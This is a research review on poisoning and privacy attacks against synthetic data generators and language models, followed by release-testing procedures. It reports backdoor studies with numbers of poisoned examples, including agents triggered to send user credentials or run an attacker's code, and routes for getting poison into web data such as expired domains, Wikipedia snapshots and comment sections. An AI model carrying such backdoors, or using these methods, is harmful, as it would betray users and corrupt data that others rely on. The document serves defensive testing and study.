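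Suppose the classifier takes a majority vote of the three closest records, and the target is a patient who returned to hospital. The attacker plants one copy of her record marked "returned", one copy marked "stayed well", and a slightly different record also marked "stayed well". If her real record is in the data, the three closest records are hers and the two copies, so "returned" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the three closest are the planted records, so "stayed well" wins. The attacker can therefore tell from one query whether she is in the data, as long as no other patient's record is as close to hers as the planted ones.

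Adding mislabelled copies of a target record to a neural network's training data makes the correctly labelled original an outlier, so its presence changes the model more. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, planting eight mislabelled copies of each target, about 0.03 percent of the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true-positive rate for detecting whether a target was in the training data rose from 7 to 59 percent. Correctly labelled copies would help to hide the target, because the model would learn the picture whether or not the original was there.

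The classifier's confidence in the right label for one picture of a ship was at least 99.98 percent, whether or not the picture was in its training data. After the attackers planted 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was 0.4 to 28.5 percent if the original was in the training data and at most 2.4 percent if it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4 percent therefore meant that the original was in the training data.

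Poisoning adds the most risk for people whose data was previously hardest to detect. For the 5 percent of pictures that were hardest to detect, four planted copies raised the attack's true-positive rate from 0.1 percent to 43 percent. Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed, because the attacker no longer needed shadow models to interpret the classifier's confidence.

In an experiment with a language model, 64 planted sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. Tramèr and colleagues also considered two organisations, such as hospitals, that pool their data. A dishonest partner who supplied half the training data raised the true-positive rate across all the other partner's records from 9 to 16 percent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

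Published tests of this combined attack on synthetic data generators are hard to find. The closest evidence for tables comes from *TabPATE* (2026), which tested models that predict a label from examples in the prompt. With 20 mislabelled copies of the target among the examples, the average AUC of membership inference rose from 0.73 to 0.96. On a table of German credit applicants, the true-positive rate at 1 percent false positives rose from 4.7 to 99.8 percent. Adding more copies doesn't always help the attacker. On a table of blood donors, the same rate fell from 1.1 percent to zero with ten copies, then rose to 15 percent with 20.

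An attacker can query these models about the exact record of interest. A table generator returns random rows, so the attacker would have to estimate the effect of the planted copies from many rows. The attack may be easier if customers can request rows that match a given patient's details, but that remains to be tested.

*What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that an attacker can also use poisoning to discredit membership inference. An auditor who relies on one membership inference test could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about poisoned data.

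### What differential privacy limits, and what audits find

Differential privacy limits membership inference. If δ is zero, no attack can have a true-positive rate greater than e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true-positive rate can't exceed 0.27 percent. With ε = 10, the limit is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that many real deployments use values of ε between 1 and 20.

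Differential privacy still limits what an attacker can learn about other patients when the attacker has poisoned the data, because its guarantee holds for any dataset. Planted records do weaken it as a defence against false findings.

This protection can make the data less useful. In Ward and colleagues' tests, LevAtt did little or no better than chance against DP-2Stage, a language-model generator with differential privacy, but classifiers trained on DP-2Stage's data also did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). In the Gen-LRA benchmark, PATE-GAN with ε = 1 leaked the least and produced the least useful data. Accuracy usually falls most for rare groups, so the noise that protects the 93-year-old woman also makes the data less useful for studying patients like her.

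Ward and colleagues also warn that a language model may have seen a public table before its differentially private training, which would undermine the privacy guarantee. They call differential privacy fundamentally incompatible with generating rows from examples in a prompt, because there is no training step to protect. This seems too strong, since *TabPATE* presents a differentially private way to make predictions from such examples.

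The guarantee also depends on correct software. An auditor can check it by turning an attack's results into a minimum value for ε. Cormode and colleagues give the formula, in which TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, and TNR and FNR are the true- and false-negative rates:

ε ≥ log( max[ (TPR − δ) / FPR, (TNR − δ) / FNR ] )

Suppose an attack flags 10 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, and δ is zero. Then ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. If the developer advertised ε = 1 and the auditor tested enough people to rule out chance, the software doesn't provide the promised privacy.

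One audit of this kind, *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), reports privacy violations in software that generates differentially private synthetic data. Cormode and colleagues name two popular programs with vulnerabilities, DataSynthesizer's version of PrivBayes and SmartNoise's version of MST. The audit also found that the common attack based on distance to the closest record was ineffective against such generators. The datasets and levels of access that revealed the most leakage differed between programs, so an auditor who runs the same test on every generator could miss a serious flaw.

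## How much access does an attacker need, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

Attacks on generators require very different levels of access. A stranger can publish web pages, while an employee of the hospital's provider may control the whole training process.

| Access | Example | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A language model writes gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents |
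| Contributed examples | A table generator exaggerates one group's reoffending rate | 24 of the 80 rows in a prompt |
| The real records | A harmless drug appears to cause readmissions | 2 percent of the rows, in a worked example |
| The training process | A GAN responds to a secret noise vector | The data, the code and the settings |
| A finished model file | A face generator produces a stop sign | The model's parameters, for less than a day on one GPU |

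The attacker's position also determines which poisoning rates are realistic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research uses rates of 5 percent or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the developer. A malicious developer can poison all the training data.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs can stay nearly constant as a language model and its training data grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger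 and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, and so must write more poisoned documents as the data grows. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1 percent would be about 155,000 documents of the average length they used. If 250 documents are enough however large the training data is, the attacker doesn't have to write more when developers enlarge it, and a larger collection of web pages offers more places to plant the documents.

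Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues measured it right after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

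### Other behaviours need other numbers

Experiments with other backdoors have found thresholds both lower and higher than 250. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) assumes that the attacker contributes to fine-tuning data as a contractor, annotator or dataset provider. About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make some models comply with harmful requests, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The planted answers contained only a word of agreement, so a filter for harmful answers would not catch them.

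In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a language model that can act on a computer, to send the user's credentials to the attacker when a hidden condition, the trigger, was met. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The agent never learned this backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger too, which would make the attack easier to discover.

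Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, about 500,000 documents, then trained the models to operate a computer through typed commands. The trigger was text that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test prompts. That figure is consistent with an average success rate as low as 8 percent per attempt.

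With an unusual string as the trigger, the 32-attempt figure was 10.5 percent. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4 percent in a single training run. Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens of training text, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage of the training text. The results suggest that a complex behaviour may need far more than 250 documents to survive later training.

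| Study | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 were enough |
| Souly and colleagues | Writing gibberish | 250 were enough, 100 were not |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending credentials to the attacker | Fewer than 750 always failed, 1,000 often worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's code | 2,500 had a very weak effect, 500,000 a strong one with the natural trigger |

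It's also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the 32-attempt figure rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

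### Why a small table is different

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a generator trained on a hospital table, because clean records there compete directly with the poison. Suppose that m clean records bear on the pattern the attacker wants to change, and that a share p of them already shows the attacker's chosen outcome. If the attacker adds k records that all show it, the share becomes

(p · m + k) / (m + k)

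A well-chosen trigger doesn't occur in the clean text, so m is zero and the share stays at 100 percent no matter how much clean text the developer adds. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. But in a hospital table, every patient on a drug provides evidence about that drug, so m normally grows with the table.

Suppose 15 percent of patients on a drug really return to hospital, and the attacker adds 250 false stays in which a patient on the drug returns.

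| Real stays in the table | Real stays on the drug | Apparent readmission rate for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 76% |

For a common drug, the damage depends on the share of the data the attacker controls. For a rare drug, a few hundred false records can overwhelm the real ones even in a huge table, so a developer can't treat 250 records as a safety threshold.

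### Getting poison into web data

Souly and colleagues added poisoned data directly to the training set, but an outside attacker first has to find a way to get it there. One way is to buy expired domains that appear in a published list of image addresses and captions, then replace the images at those addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 408 million captioned images it lists, for $60 a year. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images and made an image-recognition model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 percent of trials. They could not change the captions, but they could choose to replace images whose captions already suited the attack.

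Old datasets remain useful to attackers because people keep downloading them. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If an attacker makes a false edit just before a snapshot, the edit stays in the snapshot even after editors correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues showed that the timing of snapshots is predictable, and suggested copying the pages in random order or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to check them.

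They recommended protecting lists of images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. The checks can also reject harmless changes, such as resizing. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include hashes.

Public comment sections give an attacker access to pages without buying anything. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and simulated poisoned comments without posting any on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the pages that remained passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data is therefore

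0.034 · 0.719 · 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, if the sites accepted them and the next crawl collected them.

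But 250 comments may not be equivalent to 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on many pages, don't work for this attack because the crawler's extracted text leaves out the ads' content.

### Downloaded datasets and models

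A developer who downloads a finished dataset or model must trust whoever published it. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study from November 2026 (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), discusses how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model file can make coding agents (language models that write and run software) run an attacker's code.

Three of the study's researchers also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with such agents. The team assumed that the attacker fine-tunes a public model and publishes the altered version. They added different numbers of poisoned examples to about 2,400 clean ones. When the poisoned examples equalled 10 percent of the clean set or less, the attack never worked on unfamiliar software projects. At 25 percent it worked in 33 to 63 percent of trials, and at 50 percent in 84 to 95 percent.

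These percentages overstate the poisoning rate, because Syros and colleagues also added a matching clean example for each poisoned one. At the 50 percent setting, about 1,200 poisoned examples made up a quarter of the final training data. That share would be hard for an outside contributor to reach but easy for someone who publishes the whole model.

Poisoning initially made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On one coding benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0 to 24.1 percent. A short round of further training raised it to 35.6 percent without weakening the backdoor, so a user who compared scores on that benchmark would have preferred the poisoned model. The larger model did not fully recover.

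An attacker may not need access to training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent malicious by editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that advanced AI agents can detect these edits by looking for unusual parameters.

Synthetic data generators face the same risk when they start from a downloaded model. If the hospital's provider fine-tuned a public language model to write table rows, the generator could be poisoned even if the patient records were clean. The experiments with agents don't show how many poisoned examples would make such a generator produce false or private records, or whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning on table rows.

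### What has happened so far

Some people poison data openly. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists subtly alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to poisoned data on their sites so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it.

Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data contain computer code with deliberate errors. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and a source told the news site *The Register* that the organisers work for major US AI companies. Landymore describes no measured effect on a model and says it is unclear how many sites will take part or whether companies can filter out the data. The article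 appeared about a week after the launch, too early to judge the campaign.

Artists' use of Nightshade does not prove that it has harmed a deployed model. A company may have filtered out the altered pictures or never collected them. To show harm, investigators would have to trace a specific fault in the model to the altered pictures.

Khodayari and Acharya found hidden instructions for language models on real web pages, but that doesn't prove that a model obeyed them.

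Carlini and colleagues searched data from 2022 for signs that someone had already carried out their domain-buying attack. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed. For the CC3M dataset, they had the original images, so they compared image content and found one such domain. Its new owner was showing advertisements.

The researchers found no attack on LAION-400M, but that search was much harder. About 180 million of the dataset's images had changed since its release, and in the sample they checked, most of the changed images were on domains with no sign of foul play. The sample covered only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

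In *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use its neuron-editing technique outside research. None of Kobie, Landymore, or Carlini and colleagues reports a confirmed attack on a synthetic data generator.

Such an attack could easily go unnoticed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Researchers who receive a poisoned table can't check it against the real records. If a later study failed to confirm that the drug was dangerous, they might blame the generator's ordinary errors. If the provider had discarded the model after producing the table, investigators would have little left to examine.

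## What should be tested before release?

Before releasing a generator or its data, a team needs to test for corruption from poison, backdoors or hostile inputs, and for leakage of the real records. Published guidance covers leakage and prompt injection in detail but poisoned generators only briefly, so some of the tests below, such as planting known poison, are inferred from the attack experiments and are not established practice.

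The type of release determines how much to test. A hospital that publishes one table has to check that table and how it was made. A company that sells query access has to consider everything customers could get the model to produce. A developer who publishes a model's weights (its parameters) can't rely on filters around the model, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

### Before training: set records aside and define a pass

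The team should keep three sets of real records out of training:

- a trusted sample that an attacker could not have altered, for finding poison
- a control set drawn at random from the same source as the training data, for measuring leakage
- an audit set that nobody opens until the final check of usefulness

The control set shows how much an attacker could infer from general patterns alone. *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a guide from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, calls it essential. The control set can't also serve as the trusted sample, because poison in the source would be in both the control set and the training data.

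The team should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, describe a procedure for this. Before opening the audit set, the team fixes the candidate synthetic tables, the analyses to run and the largest acceptable loss of quality, τ. For each analysis, it trains one model on a synthetic table and another on real data, then compares their errors on the audit records. If the team looks at the audit set only once, a table passes when

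|d| + h ≤ τ, where h = B · √( 2 · log(2GA/α) / n )

d is the average difference between the two models' errors, and B is the largest possible difference on one record. G is the number of tables, A the number of analyses and n the number of audit records. With probability at least 1 − α, every measured difference is within h of its true value.

With five tables, one analysis, B = 1, α = 0.05 and 16,000 audit records, h is 0.026. A tolerance of 0.02 would reject even a perfect generator that returned a fresh sample of real data. Opoku and Banahene confirmed this in simulations on census income data. A narrower margin based on the observed variance accepted the perfect generator in all 400 runs. A team can run the same simulation on its own development data before choosing a tolerance.

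The procedure also requires a deliberately bad table to fail, to show that the test can reject bad data. Generators that haven't been attacked may fail too. In two rounds of trials, machine-learning generators with default settings and 4,000 training rows passed in 1 of 18 cases in the first round and none of 12 in the second. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of an attack. The test also can't rule out poison in the source data, because that would affect the audit records too.

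An audit set can also be used for only a limited number of queries. Opoku and Banahene simulated an analyst who knew which records were in the set and could request precise averages, but could not see the yes-or-no outcomes directly. With 400 records, 240 requests were enough to reconstruct every outcome. They recommend retiring an audit set after about half as many precise queries as it has records.

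Repeated records can make an audit look more certain than it is. In one simulation, 10,000 rows consisted of 50 groups of 200 identical rows. Treating the rows as independent produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only about 10 percent of the time. If patients have several stays each, the hospital should count patients rather than stays.

### Check the sources

Source checks test for altered records, replaced model files and sabotaged settings. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking provenance and auditing the generator's configuration. The team can compare the training settings with the approved ones and the hash of each downloaded file with the publisher's, though a matching hash doesn't rule out an attack by the publisher.

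A spot check of the records themselves is a sensible addition, though it is an inference and not a published procedure for generators. Staff draw records at random and compare them with independent evidence, such as pharmacy or laboratory records. If a share s of the records is bad, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − s) ≈ 3/s

| Share of bad records | Records for a 95% chance | Records for a 99% chance |
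|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In the hospital example, the attacker created a false link between a drug and readmission by altering 2 percent of the rows. Checking 149 stays would probably find at least one altered row. Finding one of 250 false stays among a million would take about 12,000 checks, so the team should check extra records from rare groups. The spot check fails if the attacker also altered the evidence used to check the stays.

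Ponomareva and colleagues recommend processing sensitive data in isolated systems, allowing only reviewed code to run on it, and deleting intermediate files automatically. These controls also make tampering harder, but automatic deletion can destroy evidence investigators would need after an attack. Keeping hashes, settings and access logs longer than the data would be a reasonable compromise.

### Plant known poison and retrain

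This test measures how strongly the generator reproduces poison and whether the team's own checks would detect it. It adapts the label-flipping experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose lowest poisoning rate was 10 percent. A release test should also include lower rates, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent, which are more realistic for an outside attacker.

The team makes copies of the source table and adds a different amount of poison to each. The poison should include flipped labels and a false association between two columns, and some of it should affect only a rare group. The team then trains several generators on each copy, and several on the unaltered table, using different random seeds. The unaltered table does not have to be perfectly clean, because the test measures the effect of the added poison.

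One useful measure is the share of the planted change that survives:

survival = (change in the synthetic correlation) / (change in the training correlation)

In the associative poisoning experiments on faces, about 49 percent of the planted change in the correlation between sex and high cheekbones survived in the GAN's output, and about 19 percent survived in the diffusion model's. A low survival rate means the generator weakens the poison, but it probably weakens real associations as well.

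The other measure is the lowest poisoning rate that the team's checks detect reliably. If the checks detect the poison in ten out of ten runs, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the true detection rate is above 74 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 95 percent, the checks would have to detect the poison in 59 out of 59 runs. Testing five poisoning rates with ten generators each, plus ten clean generators, would mean training 60 in total. That is practical for a table generator that trains in an hour, but not for a large image model.

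A passing result applies only to the kinds of poison the team planted. The team should keep the poisoned generators separate from the release system and delete them after the test.

The closest published procedure is for systems that retrieve documents before answering. OWASP AI Exchange recommends adding or editing documents through a route a real attacker could use, such as a wiki page or an upload, and measuring whether the output changes. The same test would suit a language model that generates synthetic notes from a document store.

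### Compare marginals and associations

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* ranks attacks by the simplest check that would expose them. Counting rows exposes attacks that change the number of records, and comparing marginals exposes attacks that change a single feature's distribution. Exposing associative poisoning requires checking every pair of features.

A table of 100 columns has 100 · 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of columns. If no pair has changed and the team tests each at the 5 percent level without correction, it should expect about 250 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at about the 0.001 percent level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent.

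The correction also makes small changes harder to detect. With 1,000 trusted records, a correlation in the 100-column table would have to differ by about 0.14 to raise an alarm. In a 15-column table, it would still have to differ by about 0.11. The false link between the drug and readmission changes the correlation by only 0.09. To detect that change nine times out of ten in the 100-column table, the team would need about 4,000 trusted records. These figures ignore sampling error in the larger table in the comparison.

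A team with few trusted records can choose a handful of important pairs in advance and test them separately. With five pairs and 1,000 records, the threshold falls to about 0.08. The team should keep the list private, since an attacker who knew it could target a pair that isn't on it.

It is best to compare the source table with the trusted sample to look for poison, and the synthetic table with the source to look for a weak or sabotaged generator. If the generator reproduces only half of a false association, the change in the synthetic table is 0.045 instead of 0.09. Detecting it then takes about 16,000 trusted records instead of 4,000, so the poison is easier to find before training.

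A significance test is a poor way to compare correlations in the synthetic and source data. No generator reproduces every correlation exactly, so with enough rows almost all of them will differ significantly. The team can instead measure how much each correlation normally varies across the generators trained on the unaltered table in the poison-planting test, and investigate those that fall outside that range.

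These comparisons can miss changes that appear only in combinations of three or more features. A table with 100 columns has 161,700 groups of three, so the team would have to choose the groups that matter most to the data's users.

### Read samples of the output

Reading samples can reveal planted sentences, impossible records and repeated oddities. The formula from the source check gives the number of samples to read. At an infection rate of 0.1 percent, about 3,000 random samples give a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad one, and at 0.01 percent it takes about 30,000. If 3,000 samples contain nothing bad, the team can be 95 percent confident that the infection rate is below about 0.1 percent.

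This assumes the reader or detector recognises every bad sample. If Liang and colleagues' perplexity detector worked only as well on synthetic output as it did on their smoothest insertions, the team would need about 10,300 samples at an infection rate of 0.1 percent and have to review about 1,400 false alarms.

The samples should also match the expected requests. If one request in 500 concerns a rare drug, only about six of 3,000 random notes will cover it. A company selling query access should sample separately from sensitive topics and from the tasks its customers request most.

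### Scan for backdoors

Random sampling reveals nothing about a secret trigger that ordinary inputs never contain, and there are too many possible triggers to guess. Even a three-word trigger from a 50,000-word vocabulary could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

Defences such as Diff-Cleanse search the model's parameters and behaviour instead of guessing inputs. The team should run a scanner suited to its type of model, inspect the network for unexpected parts, and compare the downloaded base model with a trusted copy if one exists. The team could also plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of its model and check that the scanner finds it. This last step is inferred by analogy with the requirement that a deliberately bad table fail the audit.

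A positive scan may also be a false alarm, especially if backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner finds every backdoor but wrongly flags 3 percent of clean models. It would flag about 30 clean models for each backdoored one. A negative scan provides little evidence against a backdoor built differently from those the scanner was designed to find.

These scans matter most before weights are released, because the people who download the model may run it for years without supervision. They also matter before customers get query access, since a customer could send the trigger. If the hospital publishes only a table, an outsider can't send the generator a trigger, but the provider could have used one while making the table. The hospital should therefore check the table for patterns that could plant a backdoor in a downstream model.

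### Attack the data or the model for leaks

Ponomareva and colleagues describe the standard privacy audit. The auditor plants canaries in the training data and holds back a similar set, then tries to tell the two sets apart using the finished synthetic data or model. The auditor's success rate is then converted into a measure of leakage. If the privacy guarantee allows each patient up to b records, each canary should appear at least b times, to represent the patient with the most records.

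Very unusual canaries often have the clearest effect on a model, but a generator may never produce text like them. A better canary for auditing synthetic text has an ordinary beginning, which the generator is likely to reproduce, and an unusual ending. Realistic canaries also disturb the model less and are more convincing to non-specialists. If the canaries harm quality, the team can audit a model trained with them and release an otherwise identical model trained without them, though Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to use a single model for both.

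The team also has to choose between auditing the data and auditing the model.

| | Data audit | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester attacks | One synthetic dataset | The generator itself |
| Where it works | Any method of generation | Models trained or fine-tuned on the private data |
| When a new batch appears | Audit it and count the combined leakage | No new audit if the model is unchanged |
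| Main drawback | Covers only that dataset | May reject a model whose released data would be safe |

The data audit suits a hospital that publishes one table and keeps the model secret. The tester looks for traces of a canary in the table because they can't measure the model's loss on the canary. The model audit lets the tester do more, such as supply the start of a canary and see whether the model completes it.

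Ponomareva and colleagues recommend auditing the model when it can pass a strict audit and still produce good enough data. They advise generating data directly from the audited model, because further training can change the audit result even if the additional training data aren't private. They also say a model that passes can produce any amount of data without another audit. That is reasonable for the attacks they tried, but a new attack would call for a new audit.

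A developer who releases weights needs a model audit with full access to the parameters. A company that sells query access should also attack the model through the customer interface, with as many queries as a determined customer could make.

Leakage can add up over several releases. Suppose a hospital publishes a new synthetic table every month, each with a guarantee of ε = 1 for that month's data. For a patient who appears in all 12 months, the combined guarantee could be as weak as ε = 12. Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε up to 1 as strong protection, up to 10 as reasonable protection, and anything higher as weak to no formal protection. Each table could therefore count as strongly protected even though the full set falls in the weakest category.

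### Separate leaks from chance

A synthetic record can match a real person by accident. In a table with only age band, sex and a common diagnosis, almost every synthetic row will match someone. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, agree with Ganev and De Cristofaro that a match counts as a leak only if the person's real record made the match more likely. This definition is more accurate than the Singapore guide's, which calls exact matches clear privacy violations.

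Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, separate real leaks from chance matches without canaries or access to the model. They randomly divide the real records into a training set and a control set, generate synthetic data from the training set, and search the output for rare details from both. Matches with the control set can't come from the generator's use of those records. In a finance dataset, they attribute 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal details to chance.

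Suppose the hospital divides its patients equally and finds 100 rare details in the synthetic notes, each belonging to a different patient. If the generator learned nothing from individuals, about 50 should belong to training patients. The test of Amin and colleagues rejects that explanation at the 5 percent level when the number reaches

50 + √( ½ · 100 · log(1/0.05) ) ≈ 62.2

so 63 matches would be enough. If 80 belonged to training patients, the result would imply that ε is at least 0.74. That would contradict an advertised ε of 0.5 but not one of 1. Amin and colleagues stress that such tests can disprove a claim of privacy but can't prove one.

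The number of canaries also limits what an audit can show. If an attack correctly identifies all of 100 planted canaries and 100 held-back ones, the 95 percent confidence limits on its error rates imply an ε of at least about 3.5. With 1,000 of each, that lower bound rises to about 5.8, so even a perfect attack couldn't disprove a claim of ε = 10 with this method. These calculations assume the canaries are independent.

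Testing with only one attack can miss leaks. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides software with 13 membership inference attacks and recommends reporting the most successful one. In its tests across 48 datasets and 9 types of generator, better synthetic data tended to leak more, and common similarity scores were only weakly related to the attacks' success.

Picking the best of 13 attacks raises the risk of a false alarm. If the attacks were independent and none worked, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 percent level. The TAPAS software reduces this problem by using 10 percent of the test cases to choose an attack and the other 90 percent to measure it.

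### Send hostile inputs

The OWASP AI Exchange gives a detailed procedure for testing for prompt injection. The team collects known attacks, adapts them to its own system and decides how to detect whether each one succeeded. It then sends the attacks through the same route as real input, with the production settings and filters, and repeats each one because a model's answers vary. The team should also send harmless inputs to check that the defences don't block normal work.

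For a generator that reads doctors' notes, testers have to put the planted instruction in a note and run that note through the real text-extraction software. Pasting the instruction directly into the prompt would skip that software. This test is necessary even when the hospital publishes only the finished table, because an instruction in a patient's document could have changed the table while the generator was making it.

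A false value can look normal, so the team should compare whole batches rather than inspect individual rows. It could generate 500 synthetic patients on the drug from clean notes and 500 from notes that include a planted instruction. A rise in readmissions from 15 to 25 percent would be about four times the standard error of the difference. The team can test biased examples the same way, by planting rows with ordinary values but a false association between them.

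The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The result also provides little evidence about attacks the team didn't include.

The team should test permissions without the language model, by sending forbidden commands directly to the database or tool. Otherwise, the model might refuse a command that the database would have accepted, and the test would miss the flaw. Before releasing weights, the team should repeat the tests with the external filters switched off, since users can run the model without them. If the provider retrains on feedback, it should test this by retraining a spare copy of the model on simulated malicious votes.

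### Train a downstream model

The last test checks for damage that appears only when someone uses the data. The team uses the synthetic data to train the kind of model that recipients are likely to build, tests it on trusted real records, and compares it with a model trained on real data. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking a model against its acceptance criteria to detect poisoning. Those criteria should include other measures besides average accuracy.

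In the data-chain experiments, a poisoned generator reduced a classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points compared with a clean generator. Suppose that on 5 percent of test images, one of the two classifiers being compared is correct and the other is wrong. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points with 80 percent probability would then take about 44,000 test images. CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000, and differences between training runs would make the gap even harder to detect.

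The team should therefore test particular behaviours. For a table, it can change only the drug in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk moves more than trusted data would justify. It can also compare errors across groups of patients. For images, it can average the synthetic pictures in each class to look for a repeated pattern, then add any pattern it finds to other images. For text, it can ask the model about the topics an attacker is most likely to choose.

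The trial should use the same mix of real and synthetic data as the receiver would, since clean data can make some backdoors stronger. If the team doesn't know the receiver's plans, it can test a few likely uses. None of these tests would reveal a behaviour that depends on a trigger the team doesn't know.

### What existing tools cover

The main testing tools for synthetic data assess privacy, not poisoning. NHS England's *Assessing Privacy of Generated Synthetic Data through Friendly Motivated Attacks* describes a proof of concept meant to reduce reliance on data producers' own assurances about privacy. It covers two membership inference scenarios. In one, the attacker has the synthetic data and a description of the model's design and training. In the other, the attacker can draw unlimited synthetic data from the model. The page describes the code as under review, and the site has been inactive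 since August 2023, so the tool may not be ready to use.

TAPAS, by Houssiau and colleagues, is broader and lets the tester vary what the attacker knows about the real data and the generator, and what the attacker wants to learn. It covers membership and attribute inference but not reconstruction of the whole dataset. Its "black-box" attacker can run the generator on new training data, which a customer with ordinary query access cannot do.

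GovTech Singapore recommends first running quick checks for duplicates, close matches and copied outliers, then simulating attacks to measure what an adversary could learn. This order is sensible, provided that data that passes the quick checks still undergoes the simulated attacks. Software from Ward and colleagues could supply some of the attacks for tabular data.

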